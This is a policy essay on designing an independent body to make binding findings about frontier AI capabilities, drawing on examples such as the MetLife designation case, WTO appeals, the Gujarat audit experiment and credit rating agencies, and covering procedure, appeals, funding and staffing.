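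In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking the scientists to assess the drug zilpaterol, arguing that the EU would block the resulting standard anyway. Codex asked for the assessment after its legal adviser pointed to the need for predictable procedures. By 2023 the members had agreed that the scientists' work was a robust basis for limits on the drug, but many still voted against the limits. A determining body therefore needs the power to open a case even if a powerful party has already announced that it will reject the result.

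The seabed commission is a clearer counterexample. It helps fix permanent rights over huge areas, yet its science has attracted much less political conflict than ractopamine did. One reason is that a coastal state usually gains at the expense of the international seabed, which has no single owner to object. The commission also avoids many of the hardest fights, because when two countries dispute the same area, it normally sets the claim aside unless both agree to let it proceed.

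Bodies with no legal force can also provoke fierce conflict. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income because the charts might have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions. The causes of the conflict over IARC's glyphosate classification are hard to separate. Monsanto planned its response before IARC announced the classification, but it was worried about lawsuits and other regulators' decisions as well as a Californian warning label.

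Legal force makes a fight over a finding more likely, mainly when an organised party has a lot to lose, as one usually would with AI. Making the consequence discretionary would take some pressure off the body that makes the finding, but the IAEA's experience suggests that much of it would move to the politicians.

### The case for an advisory body

The strongest argument against making the findings binding is that the body may lose information it needs, because engineers are more likely to discuss a model's weaknesses with people who cannot punish their employer for them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper written after consulting industry, academics and campaigners, recommended making Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, independent by law. But it argued against making the institute a regulator, because that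 would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body and its working relationship with industry.

American law protects accident investigators for a similar reason. People suing over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, so investigators can look for causes without also deciding who pays. If a test turns out to be flawed, an advisory body can also change its mind more easily by publishing a correction, whereas a binding finding may already have halted a product. The Blair Institute stressed in its paper that the science of testing AI was still young, with many open questions about how to evaluate models.

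*Who Can Say No?* makes the more practical argument that an advisory body, with Lagrådet as one of its models, can start without waiting for a law. The body would ask AI companies who inside them can stop a system, who outside checks their decisions, and what happens when AI develops faster than people can check it. An adequate answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others could verify, and either evidence that someone had used or tested the power to stop a system or an admission that nobody had. The body would publish its judgement of each answer beside the company's response.

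Exposure could then prompt investors to ask why a company had no answer, and hospitals to refuse to buy its systems. But the body would not test models. Outsiders would find it harder to act on an advisory opinion about a model's capabilities because they could not easily check it, and some customers might even see a finding of great hacking ability as a reason to buy the model.

### The reply from supporters of a regulator

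The campaign group ControlAI wants the British institute to become a regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* argues that companies' safety commitments remain voluntary and that Britain has no enforceable rules for the gravest risks. The proposed regulator would license training runs above 10²⁵ operations, large computing centres, and applications built on licensed models. It would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size, and a board could order a shutdown.

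Events since 2024 have strengthened this argument. The Blair Institute expected AI companies to keep cooperating with an institute that had no regulatory powers, but by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly considering whether to withhold their latest models from it. This shows that staying advisory does not guarantee cooperation, though a regulator might not have got better access, since the companies might have fought it in court. *Who Can Say No?* also acknowledges that voluntary arrangements are weakest when they matter most, because a company facing an expensive stop can withdraw or move its work abroad. It treats publication and contracts as first steps and predicts that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need a law.

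ControlAI's design has its own weakness because the same board would both define the capabilities that matter and order shutdowns. One of the proposed bans, on AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks", would also raise all the difficulties of defining AGI.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Blair Institute proposed independence in law and accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for advanced AI. It cited the National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. A determining body could have a similar relationship with an AI regulator. It would have a legal right to test models and make binding findings, and the regulator would grant licences and impose penalties. Companies would still be less open with it than with a purely advisory institute, because its findings could affect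 their licences or lead to penalties. The body would need the power to demand documents to make up for some of that lost cooperation.

### Choosing the degree of force

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that the law should set out in advance what a developer must do at each level of risk, instead of accepting promises that it "may pause". At the third level, which includes models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, a developer could not release a model without safeguards that brought the risk down to medium. At the fourth, which includes models that can automate AI research entirely, it would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. This would make it harder to back down under commercial pressure. But someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, so the consequence would not be fully automatic.

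An automatic consequence makes most sense when delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to reverse. Requiring better protection against theft is a good example, because a developer that didn't need it loses some money but can still sell its model. A licence requirement can also be automatic if the regulator acts quickly, because the regulator still decides whether to allow the release. Recalling a model that hospitals and banks already depend on should not be automatic, because elected officials should first weigh the harm of withdrawing it. The law should make them decide by a fixed date and publish their reasons, so that they cannot simply ignore the finding.

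One finding can have several consequences. If the determining body found that a model could take over well-defended networks, the developer might have to secure the model at once and apply for a licence before releasing it. Ministers might also consider whether to recall copies that customers already had.

| Degree of force | Working example | Suitable consequence for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
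| Published opinion | Lagrådet | A public warning about an ability that has no settled test | Everyone can ignore it |
| Recommendation that needs an answer | US Transportation Safety Board | The regulator must state whether it will set a threshold for a newly discovered ability | The answer may be a polite refusal |
| Rebuttable presumption | Codex standards under WTO rules | A developer that follows the body's recommended safeguards is presumed to have taken reasonable care | The safeguards may be out of date by the time of a lawsuit |
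| Final only if the party follows the body's findings | Continental shelf commission | Protection from further investigation for a model found below the threshold | Developers with something to hide will not apply |
| Referral to a political body | IAEA Board of Governors | Recall of a widely used model, or an international halt to training | Politicians may protect allies or do nothing |
| Automatic consequence | IARC and Proposition 65 | Incident reporting, stronger protection against theft, or the need for a licence | Opponents attack the body, the definition or the legal link |

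## Hearings, deadlines and appeals

The June 2026 order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. The order gave no specifics, so the company had to guess the government's reasons in order to argue against them. After two weeks of negotiation, the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, but other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

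Under a court-like procedure, the government would have had to show Anthropic its evidence, hear the company's answer, and give written reasons based on a record that somebody else could review. This takes time, but it catches mistakes. A developer may notice, for example, that the examiner tested the wrong version of its model or left a password where the model could read it.

### How MetLife became "systemically important"

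In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. If the Council decides that the "material financial distress" of a company other than a bank could threaten the country's financial stability, the company comes under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Like a capability finding, this decision is a judgement about what something could do in conditions that have not yet arisen.

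The Financial Stability Oversight Council considered the insurer MetLife for years. Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) wrote in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the council began with two rounds of screening that it kept secret even from the companies involved.

| Date | Step | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2013 | The council tells MetLife that it is under review | 0 |
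| 4 September 2014 | The council proposes to designate MetLife | 415 |
| 3 November 2014 | Hearing | 475 |
| 18 December 2014 | The council designates MetLife by 9 votes to 1 | 520 |
| 13 January 2015 | MetLife sues | 546 |
| 10 February 2016 | The court hears oral argument | 939 |
| 30 March 2016 | The court annuls the designation | 988 |

MetLife had ample opportunity to answer. Its representatives met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages, and the council gave it about 300 pages of reasons on the day of the vote. The designation failed because of omissions in those reasons.

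### Why the court annulled the designation

Judge Collyer could annul the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, a judge must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. Collyer found that the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it, and had refused to consider costs.

The 2012 guidance committed the council to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case the council assumed the distress and considered what would follow. The guidance also required a threat severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake, including $30.6 billion in one type of MetLife-backed security, and wrote that the holders "could sustain losses". It never estimated those losses, and it refused to deduct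 $48.7 billion for collateral.

An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. The council insisted that it had changed nothing. At oral argument its lawyer offered a justification in case the judge disagreed, but she held that it came too late and did not explain the change anyway.

On costs, Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that came after the designation. The council could have given only a rough estimate of MetLife's costs, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that would apply to the company. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted" (JD Supra, 2016). He had a point about costs, which the statute did not list among the factors the council had to consider, but his complaint is weaker on the guidance, because the council had written it.

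The law firm Dechert, which had worked for business groups opposing the council, argued in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that future designations would need rigorous empirical analysis of how a company's distress would cause the harm. For MetLife, the council could have estimated each large creditor's loss after collateral and how much the creditor would then cut its own lending. It could also have given a range for the costs, and either assessed the likelihood of distress or openly amended its guidance first. That record would probably have survived review under such a lenient standard, but honest estimates might also have shown that MetLife was not a threat.

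A determining body could make the same mistake by announcing that a model "could help attackers" without showing that the model met the legal definition. For the model that solved 104 of 200 tasks, the record should contain the transcripts, the reasons for choosing the harness, the calculation, and a reply to each of the developer's objections. The law should also state that the body need not weigh costs, because the legislature did so when it set the threshold and the consequence. Without that provision, a judge may decide that the body must weigh them.

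Collyer refused to consider arguments that MetLife had not put to the council. A similar rule would help the body by preventing a developer from holding back evidence during testing and producing it for the first time in court.

### What became of the power to designate

The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016. Regulation Tomorrow's *MetLife SIFI lawsuit dismissed FSOC designation process may change* (2018) recounts that the court put the case on hold after the change of president in January 2017 and later dismissed the appeal at both sides' request. No higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

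The council had designated only three other companies under this power. Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018) reports that the council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company had sold many of its financial businesses, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. GE Capital's release suggests that designation can work, since the company had made itself less risky. But the council has not designated any company since 2014. After Prudential's release, the economics site Money and Banking argued that the power had become a weaker deterrent because new designations were so unlikely.

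The council's guidance has changed with the party in power, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out. In 2019 the council promised to weigh costs and assess the likelihood of distress before designating a company. It dropped both promises in 2023 and proposed to restore them in March 2026. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would also require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy and normally give companies 180 days to fix a problem before the council looked further. The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the US Treasury (2026).

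The committee responsible for designations was supposed to meet every quarter. In CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), government inspectors reported that it had not met between December 2019 and July 2024 because the council had not selected any company. The council had loosened its guidance eight months before that period ended, so strict guidance cannot be the whole explanation. A power like this can survive a defeat in court, but only if officials are willing to defend and use it. An AI law could reduce the risk that the power goes undefended or unused by letting the determining body defend its own findings in court and requiring it to open a case whenever a model meets a screening condition.

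### Secrets, rivals and the public

The body could hold public hearings on the definition of a capability and the testing method, and close them to discuss transcripts, because a transcript of a successful attack may teach readers how to repeat it. Developers will also want to keep their methods confidential, and examiners will want to do the same with unused test tasks. Engineers might speak more freely if every hearing were closed, but outsiders could not then check whether the body treated developers alike.

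The body can publish its reasons with a sealed annex. The public part would give the score, the test conditions and the answers to the main objections, and the annex would contain the transcripts and technical details. Courts already do something similar. Judge Collyer first issued her MetLife opinion under seal and gave the parties a week to propose redactions. The opinion became public in April.

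The developer needs to see the evidence against it, but if it sees all 200 secret tasks, the body has to pay for new ones. A cheaper solution is to show the tasks only to the developer's outside lawyers and an independent expert, who must not share them with the developer. If the evidence comes from an intelligence agency, the lawyers and the expert would also need security clearance.

British courts use security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some national security cases. They represent a person's interests in closed hearings, but once they have seen the secret evidence they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that someone under a control order, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, had to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A developer could likewise receive a summary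 saying, for instance, that its model took over four networks by stealing an administrator's password.

Rivals often have useful evidence, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it. They should be able to submit it in writing but should not see the developer's secrets. In MetLife's case, a business lobby filed a brief arguing that the council had offered conclusions instead of reasoning, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Such written submissions need not slow the case down.

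The public needs a stronger right to appeal. Under American law, a designated company can sue, but nobody has an equivalent right when the council leaves a risky company alone. A council that fears losing in court can therefore avoid that risk by doing nothing. An AI law could create a public advocate with access to the full file and the right to appeal when the body finds that a model falls below the threshold.

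### How an appeal stage can void findings

The quickest appeal is to the body that made the decision. In 2013 Prudential contested its proposed designation before the same council that had voted for it, which had up to 60 days to reconsider, according to American Banker's *Prudential Gets Chance to Sound Off on Systemic Label*. This is a good way to correct simple mistakes, but people are poor judges of whether their own conclusions were reasonable. A separate appeal body, where one exists, solves that problem.

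At the World Trade Organization (WTO), panels decide trade disputes, and either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Because the WTO appoints members by consensus, a single government can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017, complaining that members exceeded their powers and overran their 90-day deadline. By December 2019, too few members were left to hear appeals.

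WTO panels still hear cases, but their rulings do not bind anyone while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Governments had "appealed into the void" against 32 rulings by April 2025, according to the online reference article *Appellate Body*. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again* (Moroses, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an attempt to start filling the vacancies failed for the 98th time. About 130 countries backed the proposal that spring, according to Third World Network. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) records that some losing governments have still chosen not to appeal, so a ruling can have influence even when the loser could easily block it.

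In March 2020 the European Union and 15 other WTO members agreed on a substitute for the defunct Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promised to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. The panel delays formally issuing its report so that the arbitrators can hear the appeal before anyone can void the ruling. The arbitrators aim to finish within 90 days, and their award is binding.

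The first case concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe (IISD, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*), and the second concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights (International Arbitration). Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined in early 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). But the United States and India remain outside, so a dispute with either can still end without a binding ruling. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* reports India's objection that an arrangement among willing members undermines consensus decision-making.

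An AI law can avoid the WTO's problem by making a finding take effect unless reviewers overturn it. If the review panel has too few members to hear an appeal, the appeal should go to an ordinary court. If the appeal were dismissed instead, a government that liked the body's findings could leave the panel empty so that nobody could challenge them.

### How closely the reviewer should look

The standard of review is how wrong a finding must be before a reviewer can overturn it.

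| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh look | What is the right answer? | The loser, especially one that can afford a second full case |
| Clear mistake | Is the finding plainly wrong on all the evidence? | A loser with strong evidence that the body misjudged |
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the body consider the right things and explain itself? | The body, if it writes careful reasons |
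| Obvious error only | Is there a blunder that anyone could see? | Whoever won the first time, and anyone with influence over the body |

Retesting a model on appeal protects its developer from a biased or careless examiner, but it also gives the developer another chance to get a low score by luck. A model with a true success rate of 52 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold on one test. If the developer can appeal a high score and have a new test replace it, that chance rises to about 45 per cent (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.26). As with any retest, the reviewer should combine the two results unless the first test was defective.

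Reviewing findings only for obvious error is fast and suits a contract whose parties chose the expert together. It suits a public body less well, because the developer did not choose the examiner and the public cannot easily replace one. Such limited review would also give examiners less reason to be careful.

Appeals would probably work best in two stages. A small panel of technical experts and lawyers could first overturn a factual finding for a clear mistake, or order a new test. Courts could then review the facts only for arbitrariness, but decide for themselves what the law means and whether the procedure was fair. Since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, American judges have in any case had to interpret statutes independently, though precise definitions leave them less to interpret.

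### Whether the consequence waits for the appeal

Suppose a model would earn $50 million a week and an appeal takes 13 weeks. If appealing automatically suspends a ban on release, the developer gains $650 million even if the appeal is hopeless, but if the ban stays in force, a developer that deserves to win loses that amount. MetLife remained designated as systemically important while it sued, but the delay cost it less than it could have because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its special rules for designated insurers.

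The consequence of a finding should normally stay in force during an appeal, but the developer should have a quick way to ask for an exception. The panel could suspend the consequence if the developer seemed likely to win and releasing the model in the meantime would not cause serious harm. Irreversible steps, such as deleting the model or publishing its secrets, should always wait until the appeal is decided.

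### A timetable that fits AI

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 49 days later (Epoch AI). GPT-5.6 followed 77 days after that, on 9 July (Analytics Vidhya, *July 2026 AI Releases*, 2026). At that pace, the company would release about 15 more models in 988 days, the time between MetLife's first notice and the court's decision. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 23 major releases from seven developers in the first half of 2026, roughly one every eight days.

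Faster procedures exist. Under the U.S. Code, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must give them 30 days to respond to certain proposed actions. It can add up to 30 more days for good cause, or shorten the period if a company's condition requires it. For formal charges, the Code normally requires a hearing 30 to 60 days after notice, and the regulator has up to 90 days to decide once the case is ready, so the process could still take five months.

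A timetable for a narrow capability, such as breaking into test networks, might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, its best harness and its internal records |
| 5 | The body sends the developer its early evidence and allows 48 hours for a reply |
| 7 | Provisional finding |
| 24 | The examiner finishes the full test |
| 26 | The developer receives the draft finding and the evidence |
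| 33 | The developer's written answer is due |
| 35 | One-day hearing |
| 42 | Full finding, with reasons |
| 52 | Last day to appeal |
| 59 | The review panel decides whether to suspend the consequence |
| 142 | Last day for the panel's ruling |

The full test fits within the deadline because the examiner can run many attempts at once. The sample licensing rule's 200 attempts of up to 48 hours each could take 400 days if run one after another, but would take ten days if run forty at a time. That leaves the first two weeks for improving the harness. A broader question would need longer, as METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic suggests.

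The provisional finding should have only limited consequences, such as delaying the release and protecting the model against theft. It can rest on a lower standard of proof, because a false alarm would delay the release by at most five weeks. It should expire on day 42 if the body has not made a full finding, so that officials cannot leave a temporary ban in place indefinitely. The clock should stop if the developer withholds evidence, because otherwise the developer could wait for the ban to expire.

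Developers will still release some new models before the process for the previous one ends. Anthropic released Fable 5 12 days after Opus 4.8. But a 142-day process for Fable 5 would have finished before the company released Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). A high finding would still matter after a new release if it stays in force for later versions. The panel should also rule on an appeal after the developer has withdrawn the model, because the examiner may use the same disputed method on the next one.

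## Who appoints, pays and staffs the body

A determining body needs members to make findings, examiners to run tests, and money to pay them. AI developers employ many of the people who could do this work and could easily afford to fund it, but they have the most at stake in the findings. The best evidence on companies choosing and paying their own examiners comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

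### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to cause serious pollution. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme already had the safeguards people usually propose. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports and close a plant that exceeded pollution limits.

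The audit system still worked badly, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could sell for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $210), although a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. In the new system, the researchers randomly chose each plant's auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. A second team repeated a random 20 per cent of the visits, typically six days later. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate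 third got 35,000.

Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Under the new system the figures were 39 and 14 per cent, so the auditors had become much more honest but were still not fully accurate. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audits under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limits, and the new system cut such reports by about 80 per cent, according to the MIT Energy Initiative. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the kind of auditor who signed up.

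The plants then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports that emissions fell by 28 per cent and attributes the fall to the worst polluters. J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* reports a fall of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollutants. In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator increased its own inspections of some plants from two a year to four. Inspectors reported more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

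The researchers made all the changes to the audits at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. But certificates and rotation were not enough while the plant still chose and paid the auditor. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Random assignment works less well with only a few developers and evaluators. If three organisations were qualified to test frontier models, each would test any given developer about one year in three. A lenient evaluator could still hope for a reward from the developer, perhaps consulting work between tests, so the body would have to ban its evaluators from doing any other paid work for developers.

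Repeat checks would also have to be more frequent. A Gujarat team with a full load made 45 visits a year. If each visit had a 20 per cent chance of being repeated by the researchers, the team had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping every check that year (0.8⁴⁵). An AI examiner who tested two models a year would have a 64 per cent chance (0.8²). It would be better to have a second team repeat part of every test. Repeating 50 of 200 tasks at $10,000 each would cost $500,000 per case. The standard error on those 50 tasks would be about 7 percentage points, so the second team would catch an examiner who had badly understated a model's ability, but not one who had lowered the score slightly.

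A smokestack has a true level of emissions at the time of a visit, but a model's score depends on the harness used to test it. If the body paid two teams a bonus for agreeing, both might use the same mediocre harness. It could instead pay the second team for raising the score on fresh tasks.

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and many did so properly once they had an incentive to. But an honest AI examiner may lack the skill to get a new model to perform at its best, and better incentives would not immediately provide it.

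### Rating agencies paid by the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Like AI evaluators, they are few, and three firms do most of the business. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed after Standard & Poor's began charging them too. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to be generous, because the expected fees were higher or the bonds were weaker.

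By the 2000s a bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. American regulations also restricted many institutions' investments based on ratings, so a top rating had some of the legal force of a binding finding. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Fees were only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and the agencies could have made that mistake whoever was paying them.

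In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64–35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The plan would have taken the choice away from the issuer, as random assignment did in Gujarat. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the plan with a study, and the regulator never adopted the plan. The Act did create an office to inspect the agencies every year and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

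Dodd-Frank also made credit rating agencies easier to sue. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that corporate bond ratings then became lower and gave more false warnings of default, without becoming more informative. A determining body could respond to the risk of lawsuits in the same way, by ruling that a model is over the threshold whenever it is in doubt.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

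Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set the first deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

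The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might examine controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of the audit. Desai's company sells AI audits and could gain from rules that kept out less established competitors, but the gaps she describes are real.

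Trump called the accord "morally binding", explaining that the companies would be at stake if something went wrong and would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). At the same event, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the commitments voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced means of enforcing them. A company that ignored its auditor might lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the accord itself would impose no penalty, so it is not binding in the sense that matters for a determining body. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord does allow that its steps might one day become law.

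On paper, the accord is weaker than the system that failed in Gujarat, which at least had certificates, rotation and penalties. Auditors' concern for their reputation may not make up for this. An auditor of OpenAI has a public reputation to protect, unlike a small firm in Surat, but the rating agencies had one too. The accord's auditors will also assess whether safety controls work, so they need not make a finding on what a model can do.

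### Government laboratories and embedded evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists wants to keep developers' money out of the assessments. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, as assessors. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for income and would not benefit from one finding over another. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, which should limit the cost of adding an assessment step.

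The proposal protects against commercial pressure better than it protects against political pressure. The centres depend on the agencies that sponsor them. One on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, works for the National Security Agency, which helps to run the American benchmarking. A scientist there might hesitate to report that the agency's benchmark was wrong. A determining body could use these centres, but it should commission the work itself and pay for it from its own budget.

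METR takes no money for its evaluators' work inside Anthropic, so the usual objection about fees does not apply. But Anthropic chooses which evaluators to admit and can withdraw their access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

Bank supervision shows the risk of working so closely. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Interviewees told him that staff had become too deferential to the banks, and one said this had begun within weeks of starting the job. If a determining body stationed examiners inside AI companies, the law should give it the right to do so. The body should choose the examiners, pay them and move them to another company every year or two.

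### Appointing and protecting the members

Existing institutions have found several ways to protect members from those who appoint them.

| Question | Weak protection | Stronger protection | Working model of the stronger form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | One minister chooses | A two-thirds vote in parliament | Germany's Constitutional Court |
| Tenure | A short term that can be renewed | One long term | The European Central Bank's executive board (eight years) |
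| Removal | The appointing politician decides | Only for incapacity or serious misconduct, with a court having the last word | Governors of central banks in the euro area |
| Funding | A yearly grant, or fees from a client free to go elsewhere | A compulsory levy | The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |
| Conflicts of interest | Members disclose them | Members may not buy individual shares | Senior officials of the US Federal Reserve |
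| Legal immunity | None | No damages for mistakes made in good faith | Britain's financial regulator, the FCA |

A two-thirds vote forces parties to agree on candidates, but it can leave seats empty, as the consensus rule did at the World Trade Organization. Germany has two safeguards against this. A judge whose term has ended stays until a successor takes over, and if one chamber of parliament takes too long to choose a successor, the other can choose instead.

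Long terms should also be staggered so that one member leaves each year. A government in office for four years would then choose four members, which is a majority of a seven-member body with seven-year terms but not of a nine-member body with nine-year terms. Nine years is a long time in AI, but members mainly need to weigh evidence well, and they can hire examiners who know the latest methods.

The rule on removal also protects members who turn out to be guilty. Latvia suspended its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in 2018 during a bribery investigation. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence, and a Latvian court convicted him in 2023. This drawback is acceptable because the rule stops governments from removing members over unwelcome findings, and a government with good evidence can present it to the court. In the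 United States, the president's power to remove officials may limit such a rule.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the Greek statistician Andreas Georgiou, which immunity from damages would not have prevented. A law should also protect members from prosecution for making or signing a finding, unless they took a bribe or knowingly falsified evidence. The finding would remain open to appeal. A developer that lost money because of a careless mistake in a finding would get no compensation unless the law set up a fund.

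### Paying for the body

Governments pay for today's public testing bodies from general budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while Congress allowed America's CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. A determining body that ran ten tests a year, each with 200 tasks costing $10,000 apiece, would spend $20 million on computing power alone. If the body depends on a yearly grant, politicians can punish it for an unwelcome finding by cutting the next year's grant.

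A pooled levy avoids this if the law sets the formula. Congress let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American companies, charge listed companies a levy based on their market value. A company cannot escape the levy by complaining about an inspection. Six AI developers sharing a $100 million budget equally would pay about $17 million each. Smaller developers should pay less, or the levy would protect the leading companies from competition. The main weakness is that if one developer left, the body would lose a sixth of its income, so it would need a reserve, perhaps of two years' spending.

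An endowment offers more freedom but needs far more money at the start. The body would need $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year, assuming the fund could safely pay out 4 per cent annually. A smaller fund that needs topping up leaves the donor with influence. Meta put $130 million into a trust in 2019 for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and added $150 million in 2022. The trust kept Meta from stopping payments overnight, but the board still had reason to care whether Meta would contribute again. For a public body, a levy with a reserve is more practical.

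### Finding people who can test the models

Few people can build a harness that gets the most from a new frontier model. Many of them work or used to work for developers, or rely on developers for research grants and free access to models. The body would have trouble testing anything if it excluded them all, but if it accepted them without restrictions, a developer's former engineers could end up judging its models or those of a rival.

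Pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary American civil service scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, and Britain's institute offered researchers up to about £145,000. The leading developers were advertising research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. A determining body should be exempt from civil service pay scales, as the accounting oversight board is. It still could not match the developers' pay, so it would have to attract people who valued the work or access to every company's models.

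A cooling-off period stops an examiner from moving straight to a developer. The audit firm KPMG hired some of the accounting board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI examiner hoping for a job could leak secret test tasks in the same way. But a two-year ban on joining a developer would deter many good candidates, especially young ones. The body could pay former examiners part of their salary during the ban, which would cost much less than replacing a leaked test.

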